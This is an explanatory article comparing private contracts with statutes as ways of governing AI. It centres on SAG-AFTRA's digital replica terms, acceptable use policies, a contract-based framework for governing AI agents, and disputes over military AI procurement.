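# Private contracts as a substitute for statute in governing AI

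## Contracts, statutes and the gap in the law on AI

Private ordering means that the people bound by a set of rules make those rules by agreement, instead of a legislature enacting them. It produced many of the first binding limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Unions bargained with film studios over digital copies of actors, agents sold licences for their clients' voices, and AI companies attached lists of forbidden uses to their own models. Legislatures addressed most of these subjects later. How far such agreements can replace statutes is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns ordinary features of contract law that long predate AI.

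### How a contract binds, and whom

A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. It normally starts with an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. University of West Florida's *Contract Law* lists four requirements: mutual assent, consideration (each side gives something of value in exchange), a lawful purpose, and parties with the legal capacity to agree. SAALCK's *The Agreement* explains that courts judge assent objectively, by a party's words and conduct rather than any private reservation. Someone who signs a release without reading it has usually agreed to it, which matters to performers who are given a form to sign on set and to software users who click through a page of terms.

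If one side breaks its promise, the usual remedy is damages, money meant to leave the injured party as well off as if the promise had been kept. EBSCO's *Contract law* gives the alternative as specific performance, a court order to carry out the promise. An injunction is a related order, often to stop doing something, such as showing a film. American courts generally grant such orders only where money would be inadequate. After a serious breach, the injured party can also terminate the contract and treat its own obligations as over. Termination does not require a judge, so a company can quickly switch off a customer's account, but it is nearly useless to an actor who has already finished work on a film. The parties can also agree in advance to limit the remedies. The replica clauses in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, the agreement between the main American screen actors' union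 and the studios, send disputes to arbitration (a hearing before a private decision-maker) and allow only money as a remedy.

These rights belong to the parties, whose relationship lawyers call privity. The textbook chapter *14.3 Third-Party Beneficiaries* gives the general rule that a person outside that relationship cannot enforce the contract. The contract also cannot impose duties on an outsider. If a studio promises an actor never to license her scan, and a stranger copies her face from the finished film, she has no contract claim against the stranger.

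An exception exists for the third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended to benefit. In the standard example, a widow can sue her husband's life insurer even though she never signed the policy. Someone who only happens to gain from a contract cannot sue. The distinction is hard to draw. Geis (2012), in *Broadcast Contracting*, estimates that it leads to hundreds of lawsuits a year and attributes some of them to the ambiguity of the test.

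People outside a contract can lose a suit to enforce it even when their interest in it seems obvious. Federal law caps the prices that drug manufacturers may charge certain clinics, mostly local providers of care for the poor, and manufacturers accept the caps in agreements with the federal health department. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran such clinics sued manufacturers under those agreements for overcharging. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the clinics had no right to sue, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case. The agreements only repeated the statutory caps, and Congress had left enforcement to the department.

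A statute binds people whether or not they have agreed to it or heard of it, and the legislature decides whether officials, injured individuals or both may enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a business for deceptive practices even if the business never promised anyone to be honest. Private agreements do not remove that kind of power. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a restaurant company's argument that an employee's agreement to arbitrate any employment dispute stopped a federal agency from seeking back pay, reinstatement and damages for the employee. An article from the State Bar of Michigan identifies two main grounds for the decision. The agency had not signed the agreement, and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty." The statute also gave the agency the choice of where to sue and what to ask for. Courts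 will also refuse to enforce a contract term that a statute forbids. The drawback of a statute is that a legislature has to pass it first, while two parties who want a rule by next month can sign a contract.

### Three kinds of agreement

A collective bargaining agreement is a contract between a union and employers that sets terms for everyone the union represents in that work. In Hollywood, SAG-AFTRA bargains for the actors and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) for the studios. The two sides negotiate the text and the union's members vote on it, most recently in June 2026, as reported in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Either side can reject the terms, at the risk of a strike or a lockout. But a member who votes no is still bound by the agreement if the majority votes yes, and can bargain for more than its minimum terms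 but not for less.

Licences are more varied. A licence is permission to use something that the licensor controls, such as a song catalogue, a voice or a face, on stated conditions. The two sides usually negotiate it through agents and lawyers, and in principle either can walk away. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on digital copies of people, gives examples from the talent agency WME, which arranged for the rapper Snoop Dogg to lend his voice to an app called Artifact and for other clients to lend their likenesses to Meta's chatbots. Some licences cover one performance for a limited time, and others give exclusive control permanently. Many are part of a larger contract. Film and recording contracts commonly contain a "grant of rights" clause, which gives the producer the copyright in the work and permission to use the performer's identity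 to promote it. A star can strike out such a clause, but most other people may have to turn down the job if they won't accept it.

An acceptable use policy is the part of an AI provider's terms that lists what users may not do with its models. The provider alone writes it, and users accept it by signing up. Most users can refuse only by choosing another product, though a government or a very large company may have enough bargaining power to negotiate. Users make their promise to the provider. The people whom a forbidden use would hurt are normally not parties to the contract, so the doctrine of privity makes it hard for them to enforce it.

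The U.S. Copyright Office expected tailored agreements on AI to become more common, at least in entertainment, but doubted that they would spread to many other industries, particularly those without collective bargaining.

### A scanned extra in 2023

Film extras, or background actors, appear in scenes but have no speaking parts. Suppose that in early 2023 a studio hires one for a day, scans her face and body, and wants to keep the scan so it can put her in the crowds of later films.

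Studios were already making such scans. An extra named Kreuzer told the news site Capital & Main that she had felt pressured to agree to one. The production had asked whether she was free for weeks of shooting, but never called her again after the scan. According to the same article, extras have little leverage because many depend on the work to live and productions can easily replace them. Her account is good evidence of how a studio could obtain consent, but it does not establish that anyone reused her scan.

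The studios' intentions are less clear. A union negotiator claimed that the studios had offered one day's pay for a scan they could reuse "for the rest of eternity", according to an NPR report on LAist. The union's strike website put the offer at half a day's pay in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession*. The producers denied the claim, according to Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*. Whichever side is right, the legal question is what would have stopped a studio that did want to do this.

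Copyright would mostly have helped the studio. It protects works of authorship, such as the footage, and SAG-AFTRA concedes in its member bulletin *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) that the employer legally owns all materials created from an actor's work on a film. The extra's face is not a work of authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that copyright does not protect a person's identity even inside a protected film, so a replica of her image alone does not infringe copyright. Federal judges ruled in 1988 that copyright does not protect a voice either, in a case that the singer Bette Midler brought against Ford.

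Her best hope was the right of publicity, a right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. A federal appeals court coined the term in 1953, but the right is mostly a matter of state law. Most states recognised it in some form. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina did not, and the differences among the rest were large:

- Many states limited the right to advertising, merchandise and other commercial purposes. A face in the crowd of a drama does not fit easily under any of these.
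- Ohio exempted audiovisual works altogether.
- Ohio and Pennsylvania required that the person's identity have commercial value, which a film star can show and an extra usually cannot.
- New York had a law specifically on digital replicas of performers, but it protected only the dead.
- Louisiana protected living professional performers against replicas in scripted productions. The replica had to give the clear impression that the performer was really playing a fictional character, and an extra might have struggled to persuade a court that a passer-by in the background is one.

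The right of publicity was effective in the cases it covered. Courts had applied it to digital avatars of football players and of the band No Doubt. The right developed around the use of famous people in advertisements, and Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Copyright Office that an advertisement with an AI-generated Tom Hanks would give the actor a straightforward lawsuit, jurisdictional hurdles aside.

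A wider definition of the right would still have left the extra exposed, because the right forbids only unauthorised use. If she signs a broad release on the morning of the shoot, she has authorised the use. The law in effect gives her something to sell, and the price depends on her bargaining position, which is poor. A statute can prevent this by limiting what people may sign away, but the older publicity laws mostly left the matter to contract.

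Other claims were weaker still. The privacy tort of "false light" requires a depiction that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and being shown standing in a crowd does not qualify. A false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, requires consumer confusion about whether a person backs a product, and most federal courts also require that consumers know who the person is.

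Labour law gave extras a bargaining procedure but guaranteed them few terms. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right to organise and to strike, and obliges employers to bargain in good faith over pay and conditions. It does not require either side to concede anything, and it contains no rule about scans. Federal minimum-wage law covers the hours a person works, but not what the employer later does with a recording. Many extras also fell outside the union's terms, so on a big crowd day the union's contract could cover one person in a shot and not another. Under one of the agreement's two schedules for background work, those terms had applied to 57 extras a day on a cinema film and 22 on a television production, with some specialists counted separately. The SAG-AFTRA deal of 2023 raised the figures to 85 and 25.

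No federal statute dealt specifically with the use of a person's image, likeness or voice, so the outcome depended largely on what the extra had signed. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, including 37 on deepfakes. Six of the deepfake bills passed, and they concerned pornography and politics. Actors won a consent rule by contract at the end of that year, after a strike of several months, and broader statutes on replicas followed.

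### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

The extra's scan would produce a digital replica, which is a digital copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness used to show a performance the person did not give. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real human but is not recognisable as any particular person. The definition in the 2023 actors' agreement also requires that no human voices the character and that the studio has employed nobody in the role. The 2026 agreement keeps the idea but shortens the name to "Synthetic", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

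Whether a digital character is a replica or synthetic depends on its resemblance to an actual performer, not on how the studio makes it. SAG-AFTRA tells members in *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) that a digital character created to look like an actual performer is a replica. Under the 2026 terms, a copy built from footage already shot for the film, without a scan, is still a replica. For a composite face, if a studio names an actor and her eyes in its instructions to an AI system, and her eyes are recognisable in the result, the 2023 agreement requires her consent, although the character as a whole remains synthetic. A face that the system derives from thousands of performers, none of them named or recognisable, requires no individual's consent.

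Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap in 2026 that he saw "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". He said the main difference is that a replica is based on a union performer, who has a right to consent and to be paid.

The right of publicity and the private licence both depend on a real person whose likeness another party wants to use. A synthetic performer is not based on such a person, so there is no one who could sue or withhold permission. If a studio fills a crowd scene with invented faces, an extra loses the same day's work she would have lost to a scan of herself, but she has no likeness claim. Only a union that bargains over the job itself, or a legislature, can limit that practice.

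## Three views of what contracts can do

People who write and study agreements like the actors' 2023 deal hold three overlapping views of what contracts can do. Some think contracts can accomplish much of what others expect from legislation. Others think rules about AI have to be public law, whatever contracts achieve in the meantime. A third group, which includes the actors' union, wants contracts backed by statutes. None of the main defenders of these views wants to do without legislation altogether, but they disagree about where most of the rules should come from and how much harm contracts will fail to prevent.

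### Contracts can carry much of the load

Olga Mack, who runs the contract-technology company TermScout, makes the practical case for contracts. She argues in Above the Law that once businesses came to depend on AI, the risks changed faster than regulation or insurance could follow, and "contracts filled the gap." Customers and suppliers had to settle who could train a model on the customer's data, who would answer for the model's outputs, and when the customer could suspend the service. Mack wants separate permissions for using a customer's data to provide a service, to improve a model, and to improve a model that other customers will also get, because many agreements still treat these uses as one. She also says that detailed contracts close faster because they leave less to argue about, but she gives no figures for that, and her company's business is contracts.

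Contracts can also draw on knowledge that legislators lack. In Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America, give some good examples, though they want more legislation. The 2023 contract at the delivery company UPS prohibits, until 2028, new technology that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce, and it names drones, driverless vehicles and convoys of linked trucks. Hotel housekeepers analysed records from the software they had to use at work and won back control over the order in which they clean rooms. Few legislators would know that the order matters to housekeepers or hold a committee hearing on it.

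Contracts also have the advantage of applying across borders. A statute generally applies only within the territory its legislature governs, but companies in Sydney and Toronto can sign one set of terms that covers both.

The most ambitious version of this view comes from Blycha, Myint and colleagues. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), they propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which relies heavily on contracts to govern AI agents. These agents are software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation has an important role, but they think the current focus on it reflects "a limited appreciation" of how far contracts already regulate economic life, including details specific to one business relationship.

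Their argument begins with a gap in ordinary security software. A company can restrict which suppliers its purchasing agent can contact, but that will not stop the agent from exceeding its spending limit on an order with an approved supplier. The restriction is also the company's own policy, which the supplier never agreed to and cannot inspect. The two companies need a contract that sets out in advance who bears the loss if the order goes wrong.

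AULA would work roughly as follows:

1. A registry links each agent to the person or company legally responsible for it.
2. Two companies sign a contract on what their agents may ask of each other, what data they may exchange and who pays for mistakes. The lawyers write it in ordinary language and pair some clauses with computer code.
3. Before an agent acts, a program compares the proposed action with those clauses. It can allow the action, refuse it, look up missing information or refer the decision to a named person.
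4. If an agent breaks a term that the parties have agreed should end its authority, the system cancels its credentials, and the other company's software refuses to deal with it.

Spending caps and expiry dates are easy to express in code. The parties can assign judgements that are harder to code, such as whether a message would mislead a customer, to a human reviewer or another AI model.

The check takes place before the act, which answers the common complaint that contract remedies arrive too late. Blycha and colleagues also draw on how people learn to obey the law. Drivers who keep to the speed limit have rarely read the traffic regulations, but they have paid fines or seen other people pay them. An agent that can recite a statute has had no such experience, and Blycha and colleagues want AULA to supply it by attaching an immediate consequence to each act. The proposal is still a design,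 and they list empirical validation among their open questions.

The design also assumes a good deal of legislation. Blycha and colleagues describe contracts as "underpinned by broader legislative frameworks", and their own example of a withdrawn agent shows why. Under the common law, a company that cancels an agent's authority may still be bound by a deal the agent makes afterwards, if the other side relied on that authority in good faith and had not heard of the cancellation. Companies that have signed AULA contracts can agree that an entry in the registry counts as notice, but whether it counts against everyone else depends on legislation. Many contracts also contain a promise to comply with all applicable laws, which adds nothing if there are no such laws. Although Blycha and colleagues think others put too much faith in legislatures, they warn of broad economic instability if states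 adopt technical and legal constraints on agents too slowly. This is consistent with their view that contracts and legislation do different jobs.

Their system has another gap, which they acknowledge. An agent could stay under its price ceiling, deal only with approved partners and still mislead customers about prices. A clause covers only the conduct its drafters thought of, and the misled customers did not help draft the contract.

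Contracts could provide most of the governance of AI only if four conditions held. The parties must notice breaches and think them worth pursuing. The weaker side must be able to get terms worth having. Most of the people who could be hurt must be parties to the contract or have a party willing to act for them. Courts and ordinary commercial law must also keep working. Two companies of similar size that trade every week nearly meet these conditions, but a film extra who is handed a release form does not.

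### The rules must be public law

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, studied acceptable use policies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they want "statutory provisions, not private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They doubt that courts would enforce many of the policies, but they would still object if courts enforced all of them.

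AI companies impose their terms unilaterally, and Henderson and Lemley see no reason to expect those terms to serve the public interest. A widespread contractual ban on using AI for medical diagnosis, for instance, could do more harm than good. Terms against bypassing a model's safeguards can deter researchers from testing whether the safeguards work. The companies also choose which terms to enforce, and Henderson and Lemley think companies may well pursue competitors long before they pursue people who use a model to hurt someone. They readily admit that regulation can be foolish too, but it is at least subject to a political process and public oversight.

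Henderson and Lemley concede that the First Amendment prevents American legislators from restricting some hate speech and disinformation, which a private company can forbid in its terms. This complicates their case for statute, because the choice for such speech may be between a company's rule and no rule. Partly for this reason, they accept that enforcing some narrow terms on responsible use would be desirable.

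The argument is stronger when the customer is a government. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She observes that the rules for military AI come increasingly from deals between the government and individual vendors. She objects more to using contracts this way than to any particular clause, because such deals were never meant to provide democratic accountability, public deliberation or durability, and they bind only the parties.

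Congress debates a bill in public, and anyone can read the text. But two negotiators can settle a contract in days, and outsiders may see only the parts that one side releases. This happened in March 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive used social media to announce new terms for a Pentagon deal. Without the full text, nobody outside the deal can tell whether its limits are enforceable.

Accountability is harder, because it depends on who interprets the words. Many of the disputed terms tie a restriction to existing law. An "any lawful use" clause goes further and lets the government use a system for anything the law does not forbid. In both cases the government, which the restriction was supposed to restrain, decides at the moment of use what the law allows. Under a standard federal contract, a contractor that disagrees must typically keep performing and seek a remedy later, usually money.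 It may be able to terminate, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. Tillipman thinks the vendor's technical controls may protect better than the contract does, since software can block a use when someone attempts it. Blycha and colleagues take a similar view, but they would let the parties choose what the software blocks, while Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle the underlying questions about surveillance and lethal force.

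Limits set by contract may not last, because the parties can agree to amend them, or the government can let the contract lapse and buy from someone else. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the second possibility decisive. He argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that if one vendor insists on limits, the government will get AI without them from another. He thinks only legislation outlasts a change of supplier or president. Congress could specify which systems the military may buy, tell vendors what to build into them, and require reports on how the military uses them.

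Rozenshtein says Congress has imposed some limited reporting requirements and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which military uses of AI are acceptable. In late February 2026, at the height of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over this subject, American lawmakers seemed to have contributed only a letter from four senators urging both sides to keep talking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Constitutional protections and surveillance statutes do apply to the government with or without a contract, as Tillipman notes. But Congress wrote much of that law long before software could monitor millions of people at once. Her argument is a strong case against leaving the rules in contracts permanently, but a weaker one for dropping contractual limits before a statute replaces them, which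 she does not propose.

Some officials object to vendors' limits on different grounds. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked in February 2026 about Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its models. He replied that Congress writes the laws and agencies write the regulations, and that a company adding its own policies on top "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He said he did want safeguards, but ones suited to military work.

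Rozenshtein makes a more careful version of the same argument. He says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then decide which missions the jet could fly. He also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to help with asylum applications or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who thinks that president should be free to drop the supplier has accepted part of Michael's argument.

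Michael and Tillipman both prefer public law to contracts. Tillipman thinks contracts give the public too little control over the government, while Michael thinks they give a company too much. So when Congress has been silent, Michael thinks officials may decide for themselves, under laws and departmental rules that he considers robust, but Tillipman sees that silence as the problem.

It is also doubtful that a vendor who refuses to sell for certain purposes is making policy. Rozenshtein grants that companies may choose their customers and terms, and that the government may take its business elsewhere. If other suppliers are willing to sell for those purposes, the refusal does not dictate what the government does. Michael's worry is more persuasive where a government relies on one product and cannot replace it quickly.

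The public-law view is right if legislatures will pass adequate rules in time to matter, if someone has the staff and will to enforce them, and if the constitution allows them. Michael's version also requires either that existing law already covers what AI makes possible or that officials can be trusted with whatever that law leaves out.

### Contracts work when statutes support them

SAG-AFTRA won its replica terms after a four-month strike. While members were still voting on the deal, the union's chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland, told senators that the terms were not enough because the union's solutions "are limited to film, television, and streaming productions". He wanted Congress to create a federal intellectual property right in voice and likeness that would protect everyone. As an example, he cited an unauthorised deepfake of him, made during the vote, that misrepresented his views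 of the contract.

By April 2024 the union had also agreed on AI terms with the major record labels, but it still wanted a federal property right. Crabtree-Ireland (2024) again testified that without one, the union's members could not control what others did with replicas of them. The union's president, Sean Astin, has since made the same case to a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Sean Astin*, he said that performers earn their living by letting employers use their faces and voices, but "in the wild, we do not own them." He asked for a right belonging to every American, and mentioned teenagers humiliated by fabricated images as well as actors. The union has backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would create such a right.

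Combining union contract terms with a statutory property right makes sense because each covers a weakness in the other. A property right alone would do little for an extra under pressure to sign it away, whereas union terms can set a minimum price and require specific consent. A statute can reach people who never signed the union's contract, which the contract itself cannot do. The property right would also give the union's members something more to license, which may be another reason for a union to ask for both.

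Doellgast and Geiser defend this position at greatest length and extend it well beyond entertainment. In their Equitable Growth brief, they argue that workers need both legislated minimum standards and institutions for collective bargaining. Their main case is Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. German law gives a company's staff an elected works council, which negotiates binding agreements with management on matters such as scheduling and performance monitoring. A 2021 revision of that law extended the councils' consultation rights to AI tools and required companies to pay for an expert to advise the councils. Germany has also had a federal data protection law since 1978.

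According to Doellgast and Geiser, these laws mostly settle who gets a say and leave what a call centre's software may do to negotiation. Deutsche Telekom's works council spent eight months in the mid-2010s studying how new digital tools would affect the workforce, then negotiated a series of agreements. Management must consult the council before it buys new technology, and the two sides decide together whether to prohibit a tool or negotiate over it. Supervisors have restricted access to data on individual performance, and must use it to develop people, not discipline them. Under an earlier agreement, from 2010, the company should use automation to reduce subcontracting first, which gave its own staff some security.

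Call-centre workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information relevant to customers' calls. Most did, and they helped to correct its mistakes. Managers reported better service scores and fewer customers calling back with the same problem. The evidence comes from one company, and partly from its own managers, so it can't separate the effect of the agreements from that of other changes there. But the mechanism is fairly clear. The law gave employees information and a say before the company spent the money, and the agreements supplied the detail.

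American unions have negotiated comparable terms with less legal support. Doellgast and Geiser concede that these agreements cover only a minority of workers, even in the sectors where they exist. For everyone else they propose limits on electronic monitoring, assessments of how AI affects workers, and human oversight in sensitive fields such as healthcare. In the longer run they want labour laws that make it easier to form a union.

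The Hollywood agreement, which people now cite as proof of what contracts can do, supports their argument better than it supports relying on contracts alone. The union might not have obtained it without federal labour law behind its strike.

Some combinations of statute and contract are weak. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company that licenses out an AI system to include a contract term obliging the customer to preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If the company learns that a customer has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley expect this to achieve little, because they see little incentive to comply and doubt anyone will enforce the term in court. The Californian term relies on a seller to police its own customers, whereas German law gives power to the employees affected by the software.

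So this view works only if legislatures act and strengthen someone who has a reason to use the contract. It fails if a negotiated agreement leads legislators to believe the problem has been solved. It also does little for people in trades without unions unless the statute helps them by itself.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the most basic question is whether anybody enforces these terms. Mack treats contractual rights as enforceable in practice, while Henderson and Lemley suspect that many are not. The legal claims people have brought, and what they obtained, are better evidence on this than the wording of the clauses.

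Bargaining power determines whether a contract has good terms to enforce. Actors could stop production for four months, and a star has an agent, but a person who clicks through a chatbot's terms has no such leverage. If only people with bargaining power can get protection by contract, contracts will reproduce the inequalities that a statute might correct, however well they work for the people who have them.

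Governments and the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are unusual parties to a contract. A government can interpret the law that its own contract refers to. A developer often writes the terms that are supposed to make its product safe. Tillipman's argument implies that such parties will not keep their promises when doing so becomes inconvenient. A defender of contracts would have to show cases in which they kept them.

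The views differ more sharply over people who are not party to any of the contracts. A flow-down clause extends a restriction by requiring a customer to impose it on its own customers. AULA would do something similar for AI agents by having registered companies refuse to deal with unregistered ones. Neither method gives a legal claim to a person depicted in a deepfake. The case for statutes is very strong if most of the harm from AI falls on people like that, but contracts could cover much of the harm if it falls mainly on businesses and their trading partners.

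Contracts can also affect legislation itself. SAG-AFTRA used its agreement to argue for a statute, while AI companies have sometimes used their own terms to argue against legislation. In 2024 a federal agency asked whether openly released models could reduce equity in high-risk systems such as those used in healthcare and policing. Meta, which releases such models, replied in part that its acceptable use policy already prohibited specific high-risk uses.

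## What performers' union agreements require

A contract can replace a statute only if its drafters can write rules precise enough to apply to a particular film and a particular actor. The SAG-AFTRA agreements are a good test because their subject is narrow, the two sides have long bargained with each other, and the AI terms in the union's 2023 film and television agreement fill about sixteen pages. Some of those terms are exact to the half-day, but others depend on phrases that neither side has defined.

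Studios had been altering actors' voices and faces with computer effects for years, and the union conceded that they could continue in line with past practice. The new rules mainly cover digital copies used in place of an absent actor and edits that change what an actor performed.

### Two kinds of replica

A studio's obligations to an actor depend first on whether it has hired her for the film. If it has, the 2023 agreement calls a digital copy of her an employment-based digital replica. By definition, the studio makes this replica in connection with her job and with her physical participation, usually a scan, to show her in footage or sound that she did not perform.

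An independently created digital replica is a digital figure that audiences would recognise as a real actor, playing a character in a film for which the studio has not hired that actor. If a studio wants a famous 70-year-old actor to appear as a young soldier and builds the soldier from his old films, it needs his signed consent and has to bargain with him over a fee.

The figure must play a character, so a digital copy of the actor appearing as himself falls outside this definition. The studio also needs no consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as parody, docudrama and biography. The parties did not try to decide which films qualify, which is probably the hardest question in this part of the agreement. They left it to constitutional law, which neither side can bargain over.

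### Notice and consent

A studio must tell an actor at least 48 hours before scanning her. If it hires her less than 48 hours before the scan, it can tell her at the time of hiring, so an actor booked on Monday evening for a scan on Tuesday morning gets one night's notice. The studio then needs her consent, which she can give either in a separate signed document or by separately signing or initialling a clause in her employment contract. Separate initials make the clause harder to miss in a long contract, though an actor can still initial it without reading it.

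Before using a performer's replica in new footage, the studio generally needs consent that includes a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Consent to the scan alone is not enough. The agreement neither defines that phrase nor gives examples. "Any use in this or future productions" is surely too vague, while "the drowning in the final scene" is probably specific enough. "Extra scenes needed to complete the character's story" might or might not qualify, and the parties will find out only if someone disputes it.

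The timing rules may protect actors more than the wording does. For an actor's current film, the studio can put its request for consent in the employment contract, when an actor who refuses might lose the job. For any other film or medium, the studio normally has to ask later, when the actor already has the job and can refuse without losing it. It must then get signed consent and negotiate a separate fee, which cannot be lower than the day-performer rate or, for another medium, the minimum in the SAG-AFTRA agreement that covers it.

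An exception covers a group of named projects, such as a trilogy. The studio can ask for permission to use the replica in all three films when it first hires the actor, as long as it describes the use in each. Permission for a later film counts only if the studio also employs the actor on that film or she has died by the time production starts.

Permission that an actor gives while alive generally stays valid after her death unless she expressly limited it. If she never gave permission, the studio must ask whoever holds her rights, or the union if nobody can identify or find that person. The default favours the studio, so an actor who wants her permission to end at her death has to say so when she signs.

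### When the studio does not have to ask

Under the widest exception, a studio needs no consent if the footage or sound stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". This is sensible, because an editor who wants to turn an actor's head slightly so that two shots match should not have to find her and get a signature.

But the exception was loose, because the words "and/or" arguably let a studio rely on the script alone, and the 2023 text did not specify which script. A studio could have rewritten a scene after the actor filmed it, had her replica speak the new lines, and argued that the result was still as scripted. On that reading, the studio would have needed her consent only for changes that were not in the script.

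A second exception lists post-production work that needs no consent, including changes to costume, noise, timing, pitch and dialogue, and "other similar purposes". It also covers dubbing, so a studio can alter an actor's voice and lips to make her seem to speak Spanish without asking her. The studio can also change lines for a particular market, for instance by removing talk of a plane crash from the version it sells to airlines. Separately, the rules on using a replica do not cover stunts too dangerous for any human or scenes in which nobody could recognise the actor, such as those with a masked character.

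These exceptions remove the need for consent, but not necessarily the need for pay. If a replica plays scenes exactly as scripted, and the actor would otherwise have played them in person, the studio may still owe her for the days she would have worked.

### Pay for the days a replica saves

Under the basic pay rule, the producer works out how many production days the actor would have needed to perform the replica's scenes herself. The producer then pays her for that many days at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher.

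Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at the day-performer minimum and scans her during that day. The studio then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days to film. She earns five days' pay, one for her own work and four for the replica's. The scan adds no pay because it counts as part of her working day. If the studio had called her in on a separate day just for the scan, it would normally owe her a sixth day's pay.

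The minimum in this example is higher than it was when the rule began. It rose by 3% on July 1, 2026, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The 2023 contract had already raised minimums by 7%, 4% and 3.5%, as reported in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Compounded, the four increases come to about 18.6%. The table uses an invented rate of $1,000 a day for simplicity.

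| What happens | Days paid | Pay at $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One day in person, replica does four more | 5 | $5,000 |
| The same, with the scan on a separate day | 6 | $6,000 |
| As in the first row, but the producer estimates three replica days | 4 | $4,000 |
| One day in person, replica only moves her within a scene she performed | 1 | $1,000 |

The third row is the weak point in the rule, because the producer makes the estimate. The producer must make a good-faith effort and use objective criteria, but the agreement does not list any. A natural choice would be the crew's shooting speed, but a producer might be able to defend two different speeds for the same film. If the replica appears in twelve pages of script and the crew films three pages a day, the replica has saved four days. At four pages a day, it has saved three, and the actor loses a fifth of her pay.

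The estimate also leaves out overtime, meal periods, rest periods and any pay an actor might otherwise have received for idle days between her scenes. She could therefore have earned more from five days on set than from one day on set and four estimated days.

The performer cannot easily check the figure, since the days in question never took place, and the clause does not require the producer to show her how it was calculated. The union can challenge the figure in arbitration, and federal labour law lets unions seek information they need to enforce a contract, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

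The rule removes most of the wage savings from replacing an actor with her replica. A studio may still prefer the replica for other savings, such as less travel or a shorter shoot.

An actor gets no extra pay for work done by her replica if her fee would already have covered that work had she done it herself. The agreement gives the example of an actor in a major role on a one-hour television programme who works for three days while her replica does the equivalent of three more. She receives no additional pay. The same can be true of a series regular, and it is always true of performers on Schedule F, a part of the agreement for highly paid film actors. A day player, by contrast, can earn four days' wages for four days of replica work.

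Similar rules apply to residuals, the payments actors receive when a film or programme is shown again or released in a new market. An actor receives residuals for her replica's scenes if they stay in the finished work and she would have earned residuals for performing them in person. If the formula depends on time or salary, the replica's days count along with her own.

### What the extra would have got

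The extra a studio scanned in early 2023 would have been much better off under this agreement, if she was among the extras it covered. The studio would have had to give her the same notice and get the same separate signature. If it scanned her on a day when she had no other work, it would have owed her a full day's pay. It could not have obtained permission for later films on the day it hired her, even for a named trilogy. It would have had to ask her later, describe the use and pay at least an extra's daily minimum.

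Extras have weaker pay terms than principal actors. If the studio uses an extra's replica in a principal role, it owes her the principal performer's minimum for each day it estimates she would have worked. The agreement sets no such daily payment when the replica only appears in another crowd scene in the same film. Instead, the studio promises not to use a replica to "circumvent the engagement" of that extra, and not to use replicas to avoid hiring as many extras as the union's terms cover.

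The second promise is easy to check by counting the extras. The first is harder to check, because "circumvent" seems to depend partly on why the studio used the replica. The rules also do not cover "tiling", in which film-makers fill a stadium by copying footage of a small crowd. Tiling was common long before AI became a concern, but for an extra who misses out on work because of it, the result may be much the same as being replaced by a replica.

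### What the 2026 agreement changed

The next film and television agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. In *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), SAG-AFTRA's magazine gives the vote as 91.42% in favour. Only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The Association of Talent Agents summarises the changes, several of which close gaps in the 2023 text:

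| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage | Definition required the actor's physical participation | Counts as an employment-based replica even without a scan |
| Which script counts as "scripted" | Not specified | Only a script the actor received by the last day she performed the scene |
| Fee for an independently created replica | Open to negotiation, with no minimum | At least the day-performer rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
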